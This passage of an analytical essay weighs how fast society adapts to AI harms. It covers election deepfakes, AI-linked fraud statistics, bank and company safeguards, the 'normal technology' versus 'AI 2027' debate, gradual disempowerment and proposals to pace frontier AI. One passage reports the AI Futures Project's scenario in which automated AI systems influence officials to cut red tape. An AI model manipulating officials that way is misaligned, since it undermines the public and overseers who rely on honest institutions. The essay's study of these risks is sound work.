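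Calling the 2024 warnings self-defeating requires evidence of a response large enough to matter, but most of the measures governments and platforms took were modest.

Events outside AI seem to have mattered more. Rumors of election fraud were plentiful in November 2026, but Open Measures' *After the Vote*, written by researchers who monitored them, describes how they faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Because the audience trusted him, his statement probably did more to quiet the rumors than detection tools could have.

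### Doubt as a defense

Voters can also protect themselves by believing less of what they see, which is a form of spontaneous adaptation. This has a drawback that no election result would show. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, an article by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026), quotes experts who think the real harm may be deeper division and less trust. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports a similar worry, that voters will start to doubt what is real.

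In an invented example, two voters see the same 100 political clips, five of them fake. The trusting voter believes four of the fakes and all the real clips. The wary voter believes only one fake but also rejects 19 of the 95 real clips.

| Share of clips that are fake | False beliefs that wariness prevents | True clips that wariness rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 3 | 19 |
| 50 in 100 | 30 | 10 |

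When fakes are rare, as the 2024 reviews suggest, general suspicion leads people to reject more true claims than false ones. It may still be worthwhile if believing a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one. Voters would do better to become more selective, for example by checking who published a clip, but that takes time.

A guilty politician can exploit public suspicion of fakes by calling real evidence fake, and researchers call the benefit the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed when it was a video. The experiments took place between 2020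 and 2022, before most people had seen realistic AI video, so denying video evidence may work better now.

Warnings about AI can feed the same suspicion. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence for the Knight Institute, raises the possibility that alarm about AI and elections itself reduces trust in democracy. If so, a forecast of harm could cause some of the harm it describes, the opposite of a self-defeating forecast. Election officials regard trust as their most valuable asset, according to Bode and Groome, but nobody has separated AI's effect on trust from the effects of polarization, politicians' claims and the decline of local news.

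### How much fraud involves AI

Four of the 78 election deepfakes were videos of politicians that criminals used in financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan set them aside as a different problem, in which a more sophisticated video might well be more convincing.

The same success rate can also do more harm in fraud than in an election. If a fabricated message reached a million people and convinced one in a thousand, it would change 1,000 votes spread across many districts in an election, while a scam that took $40,000 from each of its 1,000 victims would take $40 million. A scammer also needs only to find the few people who are lonely, hurried or hopeful enough to pay, not to change a partisan's mind.

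The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers online crime reported in the United States, was the first to count complaints involving AI. According to PPC Land, these made up 22,364 of about a million complaints (2%) and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4%). The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

The true share could be higher or lower than 4%. The FBI counts a case only if the complaint refers to AI, and a victim often can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to sound more engaging and more like native speakers. On the other hand, a scam that used AI might have succeeded without it, and some complaints may be about fake investments in AI companies rather than scams carried out with AI.

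Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are the FBI's, scaled up about seven times to account for unreported crime, so AI's share is again 4%. The estimate therefore provides no independent evidence of how much fraud involves AI.

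### A projection checked against the losses

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Its starting figure is close to the FBI's total for 2023, so the FBI's later totals are a reasonable test. Steady growth along that path gives:

expected losses in 2025 = 12.3 × (40 ÷ 12.3)^(2/4) ≈ $22.2 billion

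The actual total was $20.9 billion, 6% lower. But losses grew by 26% in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. To reach $40 billion, they would have to grow by about 38% a year.

Deloitte's projection looks much weaker as a claim about AI. Reported losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Even if all $893 million of AI-linked losses were new, AI would explain only about a tenth of that rise, unless victims failed to notice most uses of it. Deloitte combined the projection with advice to banks on improving their defenses, so it may describe what happens if they don't, but the headline figure doesn't separate losses with improved defenses from losses without them.

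Some of the growth since 2022 also shows who has been able to adapt. These figures, in billions of dollars, come from the FBI's annual reports.

| Year | All reported losses | Investment fraud | Business email compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee for a payment. Cloned voices and faces should make this easier, but losses rose by only about a tenth in three years. Over the same period, losses to investment fraud, which mostly hits individuals, rose more than two and a half times. The simplest explanation is that companies can impose rules on their staff and households can't. But criminals may also have moved to investment scams because cryptocurrency makes the money easier to take, so the table isn't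 proof that company rules worked.

### Checks, delays and refunds

The cheapest of those rules is the call-back check. Before paying, an employee phones the person who supposedly made the request, using a number the company already had. The check works however convincing the fake is, because the employee doesn't have to detect it. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI imitations of colleagues. A call to the real finance director would probably have prevented the fraud. Companies seldom disclose the payments they stop, so official statistics include frauds that get past call-back checks but almost none of those the checks prevent.

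Delaying a suspicious payment helps people who have nobody to call them back. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to contact the customer, and the customer time to calm down or ask a relative. It also delays some honest customers' payments because they look unusual.

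In the same month, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, so the bank that gave the criminal an account also loses money. Banks can refuse to refund grossly negligent customers, unless those customers are vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or transfers to an account the victim controls, such as a cryptocurrency wallet.

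The regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money covered by the rule in its first three months. Refunds reduce the harm to victims but don't recover money from the criminals. The trade body UK Finance found that the number of these frauds fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while the amount stolen rose by 12%. Some banks had feared that customers who expected a refund would become careless, a version of the Peltzman effect, but the fall in cases makes a large effect of that kind unlikely. The number had also fallen by about 20% in 2024, mostly before the rule began, so the rule can't explain the whole trend.

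The FBI tries to reach victims while a scam is still under way. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the bureau has notified more than 8,000 people and estimates that this prevented over $500 million in losses. The estimate, about $60,000 per person, depends on the FBI's assumption about how much more each would have paid.

### Why fraud is easier to learn from

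A victim of fraud usually finds out within days or months, when the money doesn't come back. Each loss has a date, an amount and a payment record, and banks can total thousands of losses every week. A bank could hold half of its suspicious payments for a day, release the rest immediately, and know by the end of the month whether the delay reduces losses. The British refund rule gives both the sending and receiving banks a financial reason to run such tests.

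A forecast that fraud losses will reach $40 billion by 2027 will be easy to check, at least for the total, but a forecast that AI will erode trust could go unresolved for decades. People don't file complaints when they stop believing true news reports. Trust has no natural unit, surveys measure it a few times a year, and any change has many possible causes. The people who could protect it, such as local election officials, don't control the platforms where fakes appear, and platforms don't have to compensate voters who are deceived.

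Attackers can also see the results of fraud more easily than those of influence campaigns. A scammer knows by the evening which message brought in money and can reuse it the next day, so defenses against fraud have to keep changing. The Russian operators whom OpenAI caught used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors about what they had achieved, and OpenAI had to investigate for itself whether their campaigns had reached anyone.

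## The dispute over whether institutions can keep up with AI

Each forecast about jobs, software flaws, epidemics or fraud depends on an assumption about how fast society responds to one kind of harm. Several writers have tried to work out how fast society will respond to AI as a whole. Some expect decades of gradual adjustment, while others expect AI to advance faster than institutions can adapt, or to take away people's means of adjusting.

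The best-known case for gradual adjustment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they expect its effects to be small.

### Why the effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument has four steps:

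1. AI changes society when people use it, not when a developer improves a model.
2. Several things have to happen in between. Companies turn the model into products, people decide to use them, and workplaces, customs and laws change to fit.
3. Each of these stages has a speed limit that a better model does little to remove.
4. The large effects will therefore take decades, however fast the models improve.

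The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Narayanan and Kapoor support with examples. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis before doctors suspect it. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect experience on real roads without endangering people. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

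If the argument is right, the slow reorganization that makes AI useful to a firm also gives its workers time to move, so some adaptation takes almost no extra effort. Exposure in the lag formula then doubles so slowly that even a lag of several years leaves a fairly small share unprotected. Low unemployment so far fits this account, but it also fits the other explanations of the job figures.

### Attackers don't have to reorganize

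The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their confidence about safety. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explained that the two rest on different grounds. Slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model the day it appears, with no workplace to redesign. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society has done to prepare.

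Proponents of resilience argue that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best, so restricting access delays misuse by only months. An attack still has to get past email filters, software patches or a company that sells synthetic DNA, and governments can build resilience now by strengthening defenses at those points. Proponents stress that this takes money and planning.

The normal-technology view's forecast about jobs doesn't depend on any particular policy, but its forecast about misuse depends on investment in resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give reasons to doubt that the investment will come. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide funding, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act, whereas the president can impose restrictions acting alone, and their costs fall mainly on AI companies. Narayanan and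 Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience so far as underwhelming.

Their case against relying on restriction is stronger. Controls on nuclear weapons partly work because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. The rules would have to tighten each time training became cheaper, and a defense that depends on one barrier fails completely when that barrier is breached. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

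Thompson worries that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, which makes it hard for anyone to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better defenses help whatever the source of the attack. That is convincing for phishing or old software, but less so for an engineered epidemic, where one failure could kill 100,000 people. Restricting models and improving defenses also overlap in practice. Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricted a model so that defenders could use it first, and the restriction helped only to the extent that they made repairs in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders useful time.

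### The boldest users and the most careful ones

*AI 2027*, a scenario that came out two weeks before the essay, describes a much faster course. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and their coauthors expect AI to automate AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Their group, the AI Futures Project, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organizations, while the most aggressive users set the pace.

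In medicine, for example, the dispute is hard to settle because each side can cite a different adoption figure, depending on what counts as use. Hospitals are slow to approve prediction tools, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

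The fast scenario depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces, not on hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model internally at once. The AI Futures Project argues that once AI had automated these companies' research, the resulting systems could help remove the remaining limits on speed, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside it. They concede in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself.

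In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Until then, someone whose task AI takes over can probably switch to another task. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching tasks, so people could no longer adapt to automation in the usual way.

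They disagreed about the date. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Most of this dispute is therefore about how fast the threat will grow, whereas the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

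*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that institutions will adopt AI slowly, but argues that their slowness tells us little about how much AI will eventually change. If machines can eventually do nearly all mental and physical work, people will have few jobs to move to even if the transition is slow. Electricity is then a good guide to the speed of the change but a poor guide to its final extent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help forecasters estimate when the change will happen.

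### What it means that forecasters expected too little

The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

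| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
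| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Only AI company leaders mostly overestimated AI progress, and only slightly. Todd also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%, though their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

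People who underestimated AI did not necessarily overestimate society's ability to cope, because harm depends on both the size of the threat and the share of it that adaptation removes.

Suppose a forecaster expects a threat that would cause 100 units of harm without adaptation, and expects adaptation to remove 40% of that harm, leaving 60. The threat turns out to be 200 units. The forecaster was still right about adaptation if 120 units of harm followed.

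| Measured harm | Share removed by adaptation | The forecast of 40% was |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | Too low |
| 120 | 40% | Right |
| 160 | 20% | Too high |

The job figures look most like the first row. AI became much more capable than forecasters expected and people used it for more of their work, but the effect on employment was about as small as predicted. Forecasters may have made two errors that cancelled out, underestimating both AI's capabilities and whatever limited their effect on jobs, which could be adaptation or simply slow diffusion.

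A forecast of adaptation can still be wrong if the forecaster estimates society's lag correctly but misjudges how fast the threat grows, because a faster-growing threat exposes more people during the same lag.

Forecasting technology and forecasting society's response also seem to be separate skills. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about even the direction of social effects, as Kokotajlo later conceded.

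### When institutions no longer need people

Both camps assume that people who notice a harm will still be able to do something about it, at least for some time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question this even for the case where AI improves gradually and no system tries to seize power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
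2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply reduces that need, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Institutions can't be relied on to correct one another, since they all face the same pressure. A company that gains wealth from AI can also lobby the government and shape public opinion.
5. People could therefore lose influence permanently, and eventually even the means to live.

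Their evidence for the third step comes from rentier states, countries that live on income from oil or similar sources. Governments there don't depend on taxing their citizens, so citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The example suggests a tendency rather than a rule, since Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

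The argument matters for forecasts of harm because much adaptation relies on people's bargaining power. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found other work because employers wanted their labor. Legislators eventually required seat belts partly because they answered to voters. A basic income is a planned adaptation to job losses, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. If the state later cut the payments, people could not threaten to withhold taxes or labor.

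Sensible adaptation by individuals could make the problem worse. It is prudent for a student to avoid a career that AI threatens, but if most students do so, few people learn the skills, and employers have even more reason to use AI. Early data could also be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

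Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, dispute the second step. They predict that human work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. In their view, poorly controlled AI will usually make too many expensive mistakes to be profitable, and regulators can step in where it is. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise, which took more risks, lost its license and fell behind. If firms still need people to supervise AI, people keep some of their leverage.

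Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that requiring a person to approve every decision tends to become a formality or lose out to less safe methods. They favor lighter controls, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns. Those controls need far fewer people than the work AI would replace, so they might keep AI safe without preserving most workers' bargaining power.

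Slow diffusion doesn't refute the argument either, because extra decades help only if people use them while they still have influence. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power and democratic decline among the risks of normal AI, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment may not be a stable scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of it for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. AI development needs power stations, chip factories and investors, which a society in serious disorder might not supply. This could slow the process, but the disorder would greatly harm the people living through it.

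Nobody has yet observed the later steps of the argument. The early steps can be measured, for example by the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Their forecast would become more likely if workers' share of income fell steadily while AI's share of decisions rose, even if living standards were still improving.

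### Measuring a society's capacity to respond

Forecasters could more easily estimate adaptation if they could measure a country's readiness for it. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues proposed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which attempts to measure this readiness with sets of indicators. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's three parts.

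| Part | Meaning | Example for a country |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Population health |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering right after a shock | Emergency services |
| Adaptive capacity | Measures that reduce or adjust to the risk over the longer term | Public policies |

Gandhi and colleagues applied this approach to Australia, using cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as example risks. Simons and colleagues adapted it to companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In their version, a company increases vulnerability when many customers come to rely on its product. It can increase coping capacity by providing tools that alert users to failures, and adaptive capacity by reporting openly what went wrong. Simons and colleagues applied the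 indicators to Microsoft's public documents as an illustration.

The method usefully makes assumptions about adaptation explicit. But it records what a country or company has in place, not how well it works, and public documents are weak evidence even of what is in place. Capacity can also go unused, as it has among Midwestern farmers facing heat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found efforts to build resilience to be uneven and largely untested. Both the report and Simons and colleagues attribute the low investment to benefits that spread so widely that nobody has enough reason to pay. For example, a hospital might be able to prevent $3 million in expected harm by spending $1 million on security. If only $500,000 of that harm would fall on the hospital, it would be rational for it not to pay, even though paying would leave society $2 million better off. A forecast that assumes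 cost-effective protection will appear on its own is therefore likely to be too optimistic. Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" can become a way of telling everyone else to adjust to whatever companies release.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days could allow

Another option is to slow improvement in AI so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up, as Amodei (2026) called for in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would, among other provisions, set a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. The period would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly out of concern that authoritarian states would get ahead.

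Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time this would gain. Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain. They generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
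| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic also postponed a training run. Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous abilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continued during the six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls the longer wait a good first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

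Whether a few months matter depends on what people could finish in them.

| Response | Time it takes | Possible within 3.5–5 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a serious software flaw | About 2 weeks on average | Yes |
| Company rule that staff must call back before paying | Probably weeks | Yes |
| US rules on DNA screening, from publication to full effect | About 11 months | No |
| Retraining a displaced worker | Up to 2 years | No |

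A delay of this length would help people complete work they had already planned and paid for, but it would do little for a government that had not started or a clerk who needed a new occupation.

In the lag formula, the unprotected share depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so slowing AI and building resilience can substitute for each other. Suppose exposure doubles every six months and protection lags by 12 months, which leaves 75% unprotected. Stretching the doubling time to eight months reduces that to 65%, and so does cutting the lag to nine months. A government could choose whichever was cheaper, or do some of each. Slowing AI has the advantage of helping every slow institution at once, including ones that nobody has thought to prepare.

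The advantage shrinks if only some companies wait, because a developer that held back while its competitors didn't would lose its lead, and with it some of the adaptation buffer. But the waiting period limits only the use of a model to improve other models. During those 60 to 90 days, a company could still give the new model to hospitals, banks and software maintainers to find and repair their weaknesses. They are much more likely to do this if someone has already paid for the staff to install the repairs.
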